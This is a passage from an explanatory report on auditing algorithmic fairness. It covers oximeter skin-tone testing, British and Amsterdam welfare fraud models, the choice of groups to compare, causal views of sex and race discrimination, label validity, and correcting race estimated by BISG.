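Only 11 of the 34 oximeters read higher on dark skin than on light skin across the full range of saturations, so the last row doesn't mean that 33 were biased. Many of the others probably failed because they were inaccurate for everyone, or because 24 people were too few to prove that the gap was small. More oximeters passed when the groups were larger. In the researchers' simulations, 18 of the 34 could pass or fail depending on which volunteers took part.

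This is a strong argument against using 24 volunteers with criteria this strict, but it doesn't show that 150 is the right number. Going from 24 to 150 would make the confidence intervals about 2.5 times narrower, so luck would matter much less.

The guidance is still a draft. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that the FDA had put the final version on its second-tier list for the fiscal year to September 2027, which means the agency will publish it if resources permit. Until then, the 2013 guidance remains in effect. Even a final version would be a recommendation, and manufacturers have not always followed the agency's advice. The 2013 guidance recommended testing on a range of skin tones, but according to a search described in Sleep Review, only a quarter of the FDA's oximeter clearance summaries since 2016 contained any term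 for race, ethnicity or skin colour.

### Britain's model for benefit advances

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. New claimants usually wait five weeks for their first payment, but they can ask for an advance and repay it later. The Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine learning model to flag advance requests that may be fraudulent, and a member of staff then reviews them.

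The department analysed the model's fairness in February 2024. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request, and the *Guardian* reported on it that December. The department found a "statistically significant outcome disparity", meaning that the model wrongly selected people from some groups more often than others. It found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department removed details from the released version, including which age groups fared worse and whether disabled people were more or less likely to be wrongly selected. It said publishing them could help fraudsters.

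The department had not analysed race, sex, sexual orientation, religion, pregnancy and maternity, or gender reassignment, partly because data were missing. The National Audit Office, which audits the department, had noted in 2023 that claimants don't always answer the optional questions about their background. Officials can't measure a disparity for a group that nobody has recorded, so the absence of a finding on race gave no information about how the model treated people of different races.

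The department still judged it "reasonable and proportionate" to keep using the model, partly because a member of staff makes the final decision. It also saw the model as part of its effort to reduce fraud and error, which cost the benefits system an estimated £8 billion a year.

Both reasons are relevant but weaker than they look. A careful reviewer can stop the model's mistake from becoming a wrongful refusal, but the claimant may still have to wait longer or produce more evidence, and people who ask for an advance usually need the money quickly. Reviewers may also trust the model too much. The department could test this by comparing how long honest claimants from each group waited and how often staff wrongly refused them. The £8 billion figure covers the whole benefits system, so it greatly overstates what a model for advances could save. A better figure would be the amount of fraud that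 this model catches and a less uneven method would miss.

As with police searches, the gaps could have arisen even if the model applied the same standard to everyone. But because the details had been removed, nobody outside the department could check whether that was the explanation.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam wanted a model that would select welfare applications for closer investigation more fairly than its caseworkers did. The project, called Smart Check, came after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority falsely accused thousands of parents, many of them from migrant families, of childcare benefit fraud. The scandal brought down the national government in 2021. Journalists at *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reported on Smart Check in June 2025.

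The model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, and the city deliberately left out nationality, sex and age. The first version, trained on records of past investigations, still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens.

The developers responded by reweighting the training data, which makes some records count for more than others. In a common version of the method, a record's weight is the number of records with its nationality and outcome that would be expected if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual number. Suppose a city has 1,000 records, and past investigators found a problem in half of the non-Dutch cases and 30 per cent of the Dutch ones.

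| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Dutch, problem found | 200 | 0.76 | 152 |
| Non-Dutch, no problem | 200 | 1.24 | 248 |
| Dutch, problem found | 180 | 1.27 | 228 |
| Dutch, no problem | 420 | 0.89 | 372 |

After weighting, 38 per cent of each group has a problem, so a model trained on the weighted records is less likely to associate features common among non-Dutch applicants with problems.

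The method worked in Amsterdam's tests, where the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at similar rates. The city then tried it on real applications in a pilot that lasted a few months in 2023. The disparity returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch citizens more often than non-Dutch applicants. It also wrongly flagged women more often than men.

The equal results on old data did not hold for new applicants, for several possible reasons. Weights chosen to balance nationality do not necessarily balance results by sex, and new applicants may differ from the people the city investigated in the past. Chance could also have played a part, because a short pilot produces few wrongly flagged people in each group.

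The pilot also didn't show that the model was better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The developers could have adjusted the weights again and run another pilot, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for welfare, decided to end the project. The city's Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, had opposed the project.

### What settled each case

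The FDA proposed to set the base metric, the groups, the minimum number of volunteers, the limits and the burden of proof before anyone tests an oximeter. This would leave manufacturers little room to explain away a bad result. But a badly chosen limit would affect every device, and the 1.5-point limit may well be too loose. The FDA can still correct it before the guidance becomes final, because the reasoning is public and researchers can test the limit against patients' results.

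In the British case, the released material does not specify how large a disparity would have led the department to stop using the model. The department used statistical significance to decide whether there was a gap, then relied on human review and the cost of fraud to justify continuing. Those two reasons would have applied equally to a gap twice as large, and could be used to justify almost any gap. The department would have had a stronger case if it had stated beforehand what result would change its mind.

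Amsterdam committed in advance to testing the model on real applications and comparing it with caseworkers. That comparison probably mattered as much as the disparity. If the model had found many more problems while investigating fewer innocent people, the alderman would have had a reason to try to repair it. But the city could do about as well without it, and the childcare scandal had left little public trust for a second attempt.

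The British department could have published the same comparison as Amsterdam, between its model and the staff who would otherwise choose which requests to check. Amsterdam's answer would not have settled the department's case, because the department's model may have been more useful. Amsterdam's case for its own decision was also incomplete, since going back to caseworkers was fairer only if their mistakes fell more evenly across groups than the model's.

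## Which groups should be compared

The officials in these cases also had to choose which groups to compare. The choice matters because anyone with a large dataset can find some way of dividing people that makes a model look unfair.

Suppose the hiring firm tests a model on 36,500 applicants, 100 for each day of the year, and the model is right 80 per cent of the time whatever someone's birthday. By chance alone, the birthday with the lowest measured accuracy will score about 68 per cent. An evaluator could then combine the 50 lowest-scoring birthdays into a group of 5,000 people with an accuracy of about 74 per cent. A significance test that did not account for how the evaluator chose the group would all but rule out chance.

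Data from new applicants would soon show that this gap was due to chance. Other gaps are real but don't matter. A model that picks delivery drivers selects people without a driving licence far less often, and few people would object. So a gap means little unless the evaluator has a reason to care about the group. The table shows how four common reasons apply to four kinds of group.

| Reason to compare | Age bands | Left-handed people | Dialect speakers | Groups that only an algorithm uses |
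|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal protection | Yes for age, but not for any particular band | No | Only indirectly, where a dialect marks an ethnic group | Only if the group overlaps with a protected one |
| Disadvantage | At work, for some ages | Little today | Often | Usually none on record |
| Social salience | Yes | Barely | Yes, once they speak | No |
| A way for the model to fail | Too few older people in the training data | In reading handwriting or gestures | In recognising speech | The sorting rule itself |

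### Legal protection

A firm has reason to check the groups it could be sued over, but laws differ on which characteristics they protect. Regoli and colleagues note that Britain's Equality Act names nine. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a longer list that includes language, property and genetic features, but it binds EU institutions and governments, and private firms only indirectly. The directives that give it effect are narrower, covering age at work but not in access to goods and services. An employer and a lender with the same gap between age groups could therefore have different duties under the directives.

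Left-handedness is on none of these lists of protected grounds, and courts rarely add to them. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) describes how the European Court of Justice refused to treat obesity as a protected ground unless it amounted to a disability.

The lists also include no reason for protecting these traits, and two traditional explanations don't fully fit. One is that nobody should suffer for a trait they can't change, and the other is that the protected traits have nothing to do with merit. A person's birthday meets both conditions, but no law protects people born on 3 May. The law does protect religion, even though people can convert. The second explanation is hard to apply to an employer that turns away Black applicants because its customers are racist. Race is then relevant to the employer's profits, but the law still forbids the practice.

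### Disadvantage and social salience

Many legal scholars look instead to the group's position in society. The legal philosopher Tarunabh Khaitan, whom Wachter discusses, thinks discrimination law exists to reduce disadvantage that is "pervasive, abiding, and substantial". The disadvantage needn't have a long history if it is likely to continue. Khaitan's test would cover unattractive people, who do worse in many parts of life, but not people with a particular eye colour.

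This helps explain why the same gap can matter more for one group than another. If speakers of a dialect already do worse at school and in interviews, a hiring model that scores them lower adds to that disadvantage. The same gap would probably matter less for left-handed people, who face little disadvantage now, although schools once forced them to write with their right hands.

It is less clear whether age groups should be compared. Everyone who lives long enough passes through every age band, so a model that favoured the young could in principle treat people equally over a lifetime. But applicants who are 61 today may have had no such advantage at 25, and they have little time to recover from losing a job.

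The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen offers a different test. A group is socially salient if people's perception of who belongs to it shapes how they interact "across a wide range of social contexts". This explains how disadvantages build up. Someone rejected by an employer who dislikes brown eyes can apply elsewhere, but someone whom landlords, police officers and employers all treat worse because of race can't escape that treatment by going to a different employer.

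Benjamin Eidelson objects that a group doesn't have to be salient for someone to discriminate against its members. In Eidelson's view, a culture doesn't determine whether a person has been disrespected. American law gives this some support, since it bars employers and health insurers from using genetic information, even though people with a genetic risk of illness are not a group that others recognise in daily life. Eidelson seems right that an employer can wrong an applicant by discriminating against them for having brown eyes. Salience is still a good guide to which comparisons to run first, because harm to a salient group is more likely to add to other harms.

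### A way for the model to fail

An evaluator can also choose groups by asking whom the model might fail. Speech recognition software trained mostly on standard English may mistranscribe dialect speakers. A signature checker may have been trained on few signatures from left-handed people. Skin tone became a grouping for oximeters in this way, because melanin absorbs the light they measure.

Whether this reason applies depends on the product as well as the people. Left-handedness is worth checking in a system that reads handwriting, but probably not in one that reads typed CVs. Even birthdays can matter, because software that doesn't recognise 29 February could reject everyone born on that day. The firm should fix this even though those people have no legal protection as a group and no history of oppression.

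An evaluator who chooses groups based on expected failures can miss the failures they didn't think of. Few people would have guessed that a model could disadvantage Black patients by predicting the cost of their care. Routinely checking legally protected and historically disadvantaged groups can catch some failures nobody expected. An evaluator can also search the data for groups to compare, but then has to check them on people who weren't in that data.

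### Groups that only an algorithm uses

Software can also sort people into groups that nobody had thought of before. Wachter calls these algorithmic groups. Some have everyday names, such as dog owners or video gamers, but others have no name, such as people who move a mouse in a certain pattern. Insurers in the Netherlands have charged people more if their flat had a certain combination of numbers and letters, such as 4A, and lenders can assess applicants by how fast they scroll through a website.

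These groups usually fail the first three tests in the table. Wachter thinks the law should protect them anyway, because their members can no more change groups than they can change their age. Five things produce this "artificial immutability":

- **Opacity:** people don't know which group they are in or what defines it.
- **Vagueness:** a bank may reveal that it considers online behaviour without explaining what good behaviour is.
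- **Instability:** the rule changes as the system learns.
- **Involuntariness and invisibility:** the system may use eye movements or clicks, which people can't control or don't know anyone is recording.
- **Lack of a social concept:** people have no words for the group, so they can't understand what they would need to change.

Disclosure helps with the first two but much less with the rest. An applicant who learns that the software tracks eye movements still can't do much about them.

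Wachter deliberately leaves open when it is wrong to use such a trait. This is a large question, since universities select on talent, which people don't choose either. Measuring a disparity won't answer it. If an insurer charges more for flat 4A, comparing the premiums of 4A residents with everyone else's only restates the insurer's rule. Wachter would have firms justify such rules in advance by showing that the data are acceptable to use, relevant to the decision and accurate. This seems better than measuring the gap.

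The case for comparing algorithmic groups is stronger when many firms use the same software. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, whom Wachter cites, argue that an arbitrary decision is of little moral concern in isolation but can systematically exclude people when repeated at scale. People who scroll too fast could then be refused by every lender, even though no one has ever thought of them as a group. Lippert-Rasmussen's test would miss this because it depends on what people perceive.

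Algorithmic groups can also hide disparities between familiar groups. If a company reports results for "winter sports enthusiasts" and "dog owners", and each group includes both men and women, a reader can't see how women fared. Evaluators should therefore use algorithmic groups in addition to the usual ones.

### Is sex a cause of how people are treated?

An evaluator who compares men and women also has to decide what to hold fixed. Suppose an employer selects 50 per cent of applicants who have never taken a career break and 10 per cent of those who have, whatever their sex. If 40 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men have taken a break, the employer selects 34 per cent of women and 46 per cent of men. This 12-point gap disappears when the evaluator compares women and men with the same history of breaks.

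Most causal analysis treats sex as an attribute that can affect the decision by several routes. The gap in this example runs entirely through career breaks, so sex has an indirect effect and no direct one. At Berkeley, the direct effect of sex on admission $A$ in department $d$ would be

$$P(A=1 \mid do(S=\text{woman}, D=d)) - P(A=1 \mid do(S=\text{man}, D=d)),$$

where $S$ is the applicant's sex, $D$ is the department, and $do$ means that somebody sets the value from outside, for example by changing the sex on the application form. If the men and women who applied were otherwise alike, the effect was 20 points in women's favour in department A and 3 points against them in department C.

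Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, reject this view. The calculation relies on modularity, the assumption that changing one causal link leaves the others unchanged. They argue that this assumption fails for sex, because sex partly consists of the things it supposedly causes. As a social category, sex includes the expectation that men do mathematics and women do something else.

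They use religion as an analogy. Some Catholics never go to Mass, but if all Catholics gave up Sunday Mass and went to a Jewish service on Saturday instead, "Catholic" would no longer mean what it does now. It would make little sense to treat how employers would respond to Catholics in that world as the effect of being Catholic in ours.

They also imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it isn't like sex discrimination, because earlobes have no wider social meaning. If society began to steer people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would be a different kind of wrong. The direct effect therefore matters morally because of the wider social pattern, and an analyst who removes that pattern to isolate the direct effect also removes the reason for measuring it.

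On this view, no neutral fact shows that the employer's gap should be measured with career breaks held fixed. If people expect women to stop work to raise children, then penalising career breaks may itself be a way of acting on the basis of sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that deciding whether such a practice is wrong requires a moral argument, which the distinction between direct and indirect effects can't replace.

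Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) argue in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* that race is a relation between groups in a hierarchy, not a property of individuals. They therefore think that fairness measures leave out this hierarchy when they treat groups as interchangeable. They would often study racism directly instead of comparing races. They cite a review of 13 American jurisdictions in which a problem was visible without comparing the results of predictive policing software by race. Nine of the jurisdictions had used such software with data produced while the authorities were investigating the local police for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices.

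### How defenders of causal analysis reply

Defenders point out that some causal tests clearly work. In the best-known audit study, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers CVs with randomly assigned names. CVs with names associated with white people received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with names associated with Black people. It would be odd to deny that this is evidence of racial discrimination.

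Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, explains that varying the names on job applications changes a signal of race, not race itself. The name matters only because employers take it as information about the applicant's race, which they can do even if race is a social construction. Weinberger accepts that deciding what counts as a signal of race involves sociological and moral questions, but thinks an experimenter can answer them and still run a causal test.

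Kohler-Hausmann anticipates part of this reply in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. The title refers to a sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, goes around New York made up as a white man. Kohler-Hausmann grants that one can get around the practical difficulty of changing someone's apparent race, but argues that the usual causal model rests on a mistaken view of what race is.

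Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, try to answer that objection as well by comparing race to the colour red. Suppose a bird pecks at anything red. It pecks at an object because the object is red, even though nothing can be red without being crimson, scarlet or some other shade. "Red" and "crimson" describe the same cause at different levels of detail. They argue that race is likewise a higher-level description of the features and relations that constitute it, so it can have effects even though one can't change it while leaving all of those features alone.

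This seems a good answer to the claim that causal models can't represent race. But Mossé and colleagues accept that the analyst still has to specify which features belong to race or sex, and that others can challenge the list. In the hiring example, one analyst could count career breaks as part of sex and report an effect of 12 points, while another could leave them out and report zero. The critics, in turn, don't dismiss empirical tests of discrimination. *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* argues that such tests must rest on a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment.

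So both sides should expect the employer to explain why it treats career breaks as separate from sex. Tracing the routes is useful even if they all count as discrimination, because the remedies differ. An employer that reacts badly to women's names could hide the names, but that would not reduce a gap caused by its rule about career breaks.

### Who decides which group someone belongs to

Some researchers try to avoid the dispute by replacing race with the decision-maker's perception of race. Weinberger objects that an employer's perception can't explain why an applicant lacks qualifications that earlier discrimination denied them. But perception is the right measure for some purposes. Hanna and colleagues adapt sociologist Wendy Roth's list, which matches ways of measuring race to the questions each may suit.

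| Way of measuring race | Example of a question it may suit |
|---|---|
| The person's own choice on a form | How do rates of illness differ? |
| An observer's judgement on sight | Do police stop some people more often? |
| An observer's judgement after talking to the person | Do employers or landlords discriminate, for example by accent? |
| The race the person thinks others see | How much discrimination do people feel they face? |
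| Physical features such as skin colour | Do darker-skinned people get worse treatment? |

The measured gap can differ a lot depending on whether applicants are grouped by perceived or self-identified race. Suppose recruiters select 40 per cent of the applicants they take to be white and 20 per cent of those they take to be Black. They mistake 30 per cent of the applicants who identify as Black for white, but never mistake applicants who identify as white for Black. The gap is 20 percentage points by perceived race but only 14 by self-identified race, because the recruiters select 26 per cent of those who identify as Black. The 20-point gap is the better measure of how the recruiters behave, while the 14-point gap better reflects what happens to Black applicants as a whole.

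Official records may contain either kind of information, or a mixture. The US census relied on interviewers' judgements until 1960, when it began to ask people to identify themselves. In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica used the race that the Broward County Sheriff's Office had recorded for each defendant. Hanna and colleagues asked one of the journalists how the office had determined defendants' race, and he didn't know. Much of the research on fair machine learning uses these labels, although their origin is unknown.

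A person's recorded race can depend on the outcome being measured. Suppose 10 per cent of Black people and 10 per cent of white people are arrested, and there are 1,000 people in each group. If officers record one in ten of the arrested white people as Black, the arrest rate becomes 10.9 per cent for people recorded as Black and 9.1 per cent for people recorded as white. The records show a gap even though the police arrested both groups at the same rate. Some research has found that people's recorded or self-reported race changes after events such as imprisonment, though critics attribute this to measurement error. *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2018) recommends storing with each label who assigned it, when, and in what circumstances.

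Firms can ask people which groups they belong to, but many people are reluctant to say. Regoli and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act lets developers process such sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Companies can also infer membership without asking. Facebook once let advertisers target people by "ethnic affinity", which it inferred from the pages they engaged with. It maintained that this was not the same as race, but advertisers could still use it to keep housing adverts from Black users. An auditor of those adverts would therefore have needed both Facebook's categories and the users' own.

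Benthall and Haynes are uneasy about using racial categories at all, even to correct an injustice. Governments created these categories to rank people, and every new use helps to make them seem natural. But a system that ignores race will reproduce existing inequality. They propose looking for segregation without using racial labels, starting from the dissimilarity index:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left\lvert \frac{w_i}{W} - \frac{b_i}{B} \right\rvert,$$

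where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the white and Black populations of area $i$, and $W$ and $B$ are the totals. If 80 per cent of a town's white residents and 30 per cent of its Black residents live in the north, and the rest live in the south, $D$ is 0.5. Complete segregation gives 1. Benthall and Haynes would have software use data on appearance, class and ancestry to find the groups that live most separately, and a developer would then try to treat those groups equally.

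Hanna and colleagues share the worry but disagree with the solution. They expect people to interpret the inferred groups as races anyway, and they doubt that groups based on where people live would suit a study of courts or employers. They also object that race still affects how people treat one another, even if an algorithm replaces it with other categories. This last objection seems decisive for an audit of hiring. An auditor might use the inferred groups to find that applicants from an isolated part of town do badly, but to find out whether recruiters treat Black applicants worse, the auditor needs to know which applicants the recruiters think are Black.

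## How to test whether a grouping is meaningful

Even when an evaluator has a good reason to compare races or age groups, the labels may be wrong, or one category may combine people for whom the model performs very differently. Evaluators can check for these problems, but no statistical check can show that a group matters morally.

### Do the labels measure the right thing?

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) borrows its checks from psychology, education and political science, where researchers often study things they can't observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. An evaluator who wants to compare applicants by socioeconomic status has to use a stand-in such as income, and should ask whether a second measurement would give the same result (reliability) and whether the stand-in actually measures socioeconomic status (validity).

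To test reliability, the evaluator measures the same people twice and counts how many change groups. Jacobs and Wallach give an example from Britain's Universal Credit, which assessed claimants' income over one-month periods. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month. The developers could have caught this by checking whether a claimant's measured income changed when the period started on a different day. A change between two measurements isn't always an error, since people can become poorer or come to identify with a different race. A label can also be reliable but wrong, as when software that guesses race from surnames makes the same mistake every time.

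Validity takes more work. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, which the table applies to grouping people by income.

| Aspect | What to ask about income groups |
|---|---|
| Face | Do they look plausible, with chief executives near the top and baristas near the bottom? |
| Content | What do they leave out? An artist with a fortune but little income would count as poor. |
| Convergent | Do they roughly agree with an established measure that also covers wealth, education and occupation? |
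| Discriminant | Do they pick up something else? A perfect match with sex would be a bad sign. |
| Predictive | Do they predict related facts that nobody used to define them, such as what people buy? |
| Hypothesis | Do they reproduce known findings, such as worse health among poorer people? |
| Consequential | What happens to people when an organisation uses them? |

A grouping can do well on some of these tests and badly on others, and Jacobs and Wallach argue that validity is always a matter of degree. They also warn that agreement between two measures is weak evidence if both have the same flaw. For example, two personnel databases may list the same race for everyone because one was copied from the other.

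The same worker could fall into different racial groups in different years of American workforce statistics. The EEOC (2026) reports that on its first annual form, in 1966, it told employers to judge each worker's race by sight. Since 2005 it has preferred that workers identify themselves. People with origins in Southeast Asia belonged to none of the minority groups on the first form. They counted as white on forms for local governments and schools in 1973 and 1974, and as "Asian or Pacific Islander" on the 1978 employers' form. Differences in racial gaps across those years may therefore reflect the new definitions as well as any change at work.

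### Looking inside a category

Even accurate labels can be too broad. Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of Chinese and Indian patients, and its risk model is 92 per cent accurate for the Chinese patients and 76 per cent accurate for the Indian patients. The hospital records both groups as "Asian", and the model's accuracy for that category is 84 per cent. The hospital also has equal numbers of Mexican and Cuban patients, for whom the model is 87 and 85 per cent accurate. It records both groups as "Hispanic", a category with 86 per cent accuracy. An auditor who compares only the two broad categories finds a two-point gap and misses the 16-point gap between Chinese and Indian patients.

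The auditor can measure how much the broad labels hide by splitting the variance:

$$\underbrace{\sum_j w_j(m_j - \bar{m})^2}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\sum_k W_k(M_k - \bar{m})^2}_{\text{between categories}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \sum_{j \in k} w_j(m_j - M_k)^2}_{\text{within categories}}$$

Here $m_j$ and $w_j$ are the accuracy and population share of each narrow group, $M_k$ and $W_k$ are those of each broad category, and $\bar{m}$ is overall accuracy. If the two categories are the same size, the total is 33.5 squared points, of which only 1 lies between the categories. With real data, the auditor would also have to subtract sampling error, which is larger for the narrow groups.

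In 2023 Movva and colleagues found that clinical risk scores in American emergency department records performed differently for narrower groups within the same broad racial category. Performance often varied more within these categories than between them.

Later research has often kept the broad categories. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025) estimated how high a patient's risk of death had to be before an American hospital admitted them. The figure was 0.8 per cent for Asian patients and 0.3 to 0.4 per cent for white, Black and Hispanic patients. This could be an important disparity, but the analysis can't show whether it affected Chinese and Indian patients equally. The study left out Native American patients because there were too few, and patients recorded as "Other" because the label was too vague.

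Local practice also affects which groups researchers compare. *Fairness-Aware Interpretable Modeling (FAIM) for Trustworthy Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2024) used one "Asian" category for a hospital in Boston but separated Chinese, Indian and Malay patients at a hospital in Singapore. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) used separate Asian and Hispanic categories for one set of American records. For another set, it merged both into "Other", along with patients who had declined to state their race, which would make a gap for "Other" almost impossible to interpret.

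The usual reason given for merging groups is that some are too small to analyze separately, and it is a fair one. *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (2025) notes that earlier American studies mostly compared white, Black and Hispanic patients because they had too few patients from other groups. But merging only hides the shortage of data. An auditor who can't split a merged category should report which groups it contains and how many people are in each.

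No category is perfectly uniform, so an auditor needs to know when to stop splitting it into smaller groups. One sensible rule is to split a category only when its members differ in something that could affect the model, such as language or rates of disease.

### Moving the boundaries of age bands

Age has no natural categories, so an evaluator should check whether a gap between age groups persists when the boundaries move. In the hiring example, Model A was 91 per cent accurate for applicants under 30 and 80 per cent accurate for those aged 60 and over. Suppose it was 89 per cent accurate for the 500 applicants aged 55 to 59, 88 per cent for the 600 aged 60 to 64, and 68 per cent for the 400 aged 65 and over.

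| Oldest band starts at | Accuracy in that band | Gap from under-30s |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 83% | 8 points |
| 60 | 80% | 11 points |
| 65 | 68% | 23 points |

The model does worse for the oldest band in every row, so the gap isn't just a result of putting the boundary at 60. But the gap nearly triples across the rows, and the problem is concentrated among people over 65. With broad bands, the firm might have wasted effort on applicants aged 60 to 64, for whom the model works almost as well as for anyone else.

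The test can't show which boundary is correct. A lawyer might want one at 40, where federal protection against age discrimination begins in the United States, while an engineer might prefer 65 because the errors start there. An evaluator who tries many boundaries and reports the worst will also exaggerate the gap. To allow for this, the evaluator can shuffle the applicants' ages at random, repeat the whole search, and see how large a gap usually appears by chance. Plotting accuracy against age before drawing any bands often helps.

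### Comparing the gap with random groups

The same kind of shuffling, which *KAISEN* uses in its permutation test, can show how a whole grouping compares with random partitions into groups of the same sizes. If $B$ is the number of random partitions, and $b$ of them have a disparity at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}.$$

Model A is 88 per cent accurate overall. Randomly dividing the applicants into five groups of 1,000 would produce an average gap of about 2.4 points between the highest and lowest group accuracy, so the 11-point gap between age groups is far larger than chance would explain. With 40 random groups of 125, the average gap would be nearly 13 points. A 13-point gap between 40 language groups of that size would therefore be unremarkable, although it is larger than the gap between age groups. Random partitions give each grouping its own baseline,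 so the evaluator can compare groupings with different numbers of groups.

A grouping that does no better than a random one on this test may still matter, because the test can miss a serious disadvantage in a small group. The test is valid only for groups defined without looking at the model's errors, which rules out groups such as people born on the 50 lowest-scoring birthdays.

### Looking for a more direct variable

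Suppose the firm finds that Model A reads typed applications well but struggles with scanned ones, and that older applicants send far more scans.

| | Share who send scans | Accuracy, typed | Accuracy, scanned | Accuracy, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 4% | 92% | 68% | 91% |
| 60 and over | 50% | 92% | 68% | 80% |

Age makes no difference among people who send the same kind of application, so the type of document explains the whole gap between age groups. The firm now knows to repair the software that reads scans. A fix aimed at age, such as a different decision cutoff for older applicants, would miss young people who send scans and do nothing useful for older people who type.

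Finding the cause of the gap doesn't make it acceptable. Older applicants still get worse decisions, and the firm chose to use software that can't read their applications. The firm should report both comparisons, because the one by age revealed the harm and the one by document type explained it.

The test can also fail because the direct variable is badly recorded. Suppose the firm's records get the document type wrong for one application in five. Among applications recorded as scans, accuracy is about 89 per cent for the under-30s and 73 per cent for the over-60s, because most of the younger applicants in fact typed theirs. An evaluator would see a 16-point gap and might wrongly conclude that age matters in its own right. A leftover gap is therefore weak evidence that a grouping matters until someone has checked the records.

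### Guessing race from names and addresses

Many organisations have no record of race, so auditors estimate it. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) describes a common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It uses a census list of surnames and the racial make-up of a person's neighbourhood to estimate the probability that they identify with each of six groups. A newer version also uses first names.

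The calculation applies Bayes' rule and assumes that, within each race, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated:

$$P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname, area}) \propto P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname}) \times P(\text{area} \mid \text{race}).$$

Suppose 60 per cent of people with a certain surname are white, 30 per cent are Black and 10 per cent belong to other groups. Someone with that surname lives in an area that is home to one in every 200,000 white Americans, one in 20,000 Black Americans and one in 100,000 others. Multiplying each share by the matching fraction gives 0.3, 1.5 and 0.1 per 100,000. Dividing each result by their total, 1.9, gives a 79 per cent chance that the person is Black and a 16 per cent chance that they are white. Based on surname alone, the chance that they are white would have been 60 per cent.

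An auditor can put each person in their most likely group or count them fractionally, for example as 0.79 of a Black applicant and 0.16 of a white one. Wastvedt and colleagues generally prefer fractions because they keep more information, but both methods can give the wrong gap between groups.

Suppose a model selects 50 per cent of 1,000 white applicants and 30 per cent of 1,000 Black applicants, a true gap of 20 percentage points. Suppose also that inferred race labels are right for 80 per cent of each group, and that within each race the mislabelled applicants are selected at the same rate as everyone else. The group labelled white then contains 800 white applicants, of whom 400 are selected, and 200 Black applicants, of whom 60 are selected, so its selection rate is 46 per cent. The group labelled Black contains 800 Black applicants, of whom 240 are selected, and 200 white applicants,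 of whom 100 are selected, so its rate is 34 per cent. The gap measured with the inferred labels is therefore 12 points.

In general, errors of this kind multiply the true gap by $a + b - 1$, where $a$ and $b$ are the shares of people in each labelled group who really belong there. Here the factor is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, so an auditor who knows the error rates can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap of 12 by 0.6.

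The shrinkage is much worse for small minorities. If there were 9,000 white applicants and 1,000 Black ones, and the labels were still right for 80 per cent of each group, most of the people labelled Black would be white, so the 20-point gap would appear as less than 6 points.

### When the mistakes depend on the outcome

This correction fails if selected and rejected applicants are mislabelled at different rates. In every row of the next table, the groups are equal in size, the true gap is 20 points, and the labels are right for 80 per cent of each group.

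| Selected among 200 mislabelled Black applicants | Selected among 200 mislabelled white applicants | Rate, labelled Black | Rate, labelled white | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 34% | 46% | 12 points |
| 150 | 50 | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| 20 | 140 | 42% | 38% | −4 points |

The second row could easily happen. BISG is more likely to misclassify Black people as white if they live in mostly white neighbourhoods. If the model is also more likely to select applicants from those neighbourhoods, the Black applicants it selects will often count as white, and the gap will look twice its real size. In the third row, the gap appears to favour Black applicants.

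An auditor who sees rates of 34 and 46 per cent, and knows only that 200 people in each group were mislabelled, cannot tell which group was favoured. The true gap could be anything from 52 points in favour of white applicants to 28 points in favour of Black applicants.

Wastvedt and colleagues narrow this range by asking the auditor for an assumption about the errors. For selection rates, their formula for the bias is

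$$\text{bias} = \frac{(1-r_a)\,r\,\epsilon - r_a(1-r)\,\epsilon'}{P(A=a)},$$

where $r$ is the overall selection rate, $r_a$ is the rate calculated for group $a$ from the inferred labels, and $P(A=a)$ is the group's true share of applicants. The two unknowns are $\epsilon$, the average error in the membership probabilities among selected applicants, and $\epsilon'$, the same error among rejected applicants. If BISG implies that 43 per cent of selected applicants are Black, and the truth is 38 per cent, $\epsilon$ is 0.05.

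The auditor picks a plausible range for each error and subtracts the resulting bias. In the example, if both errors could be up to five percentage points in either direction, the true gap lies between about 2 and 22 points. To allow for sampling error, the auditor repeats the calculation on bootstrap samples and keeps the widest limits. With enough data, the final interval contains the true gap at least as often as intended if the real errors fall within the chosen ranges.

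The method also works for other measures, such as false negative rates. Wastvedt and colleagues applied it to a tool that guides osteoporosis treatment. They prove tighter bounds for some measures, but these need further assumptions and information from outside the observed data, such as each group's share of the people who have a disease.

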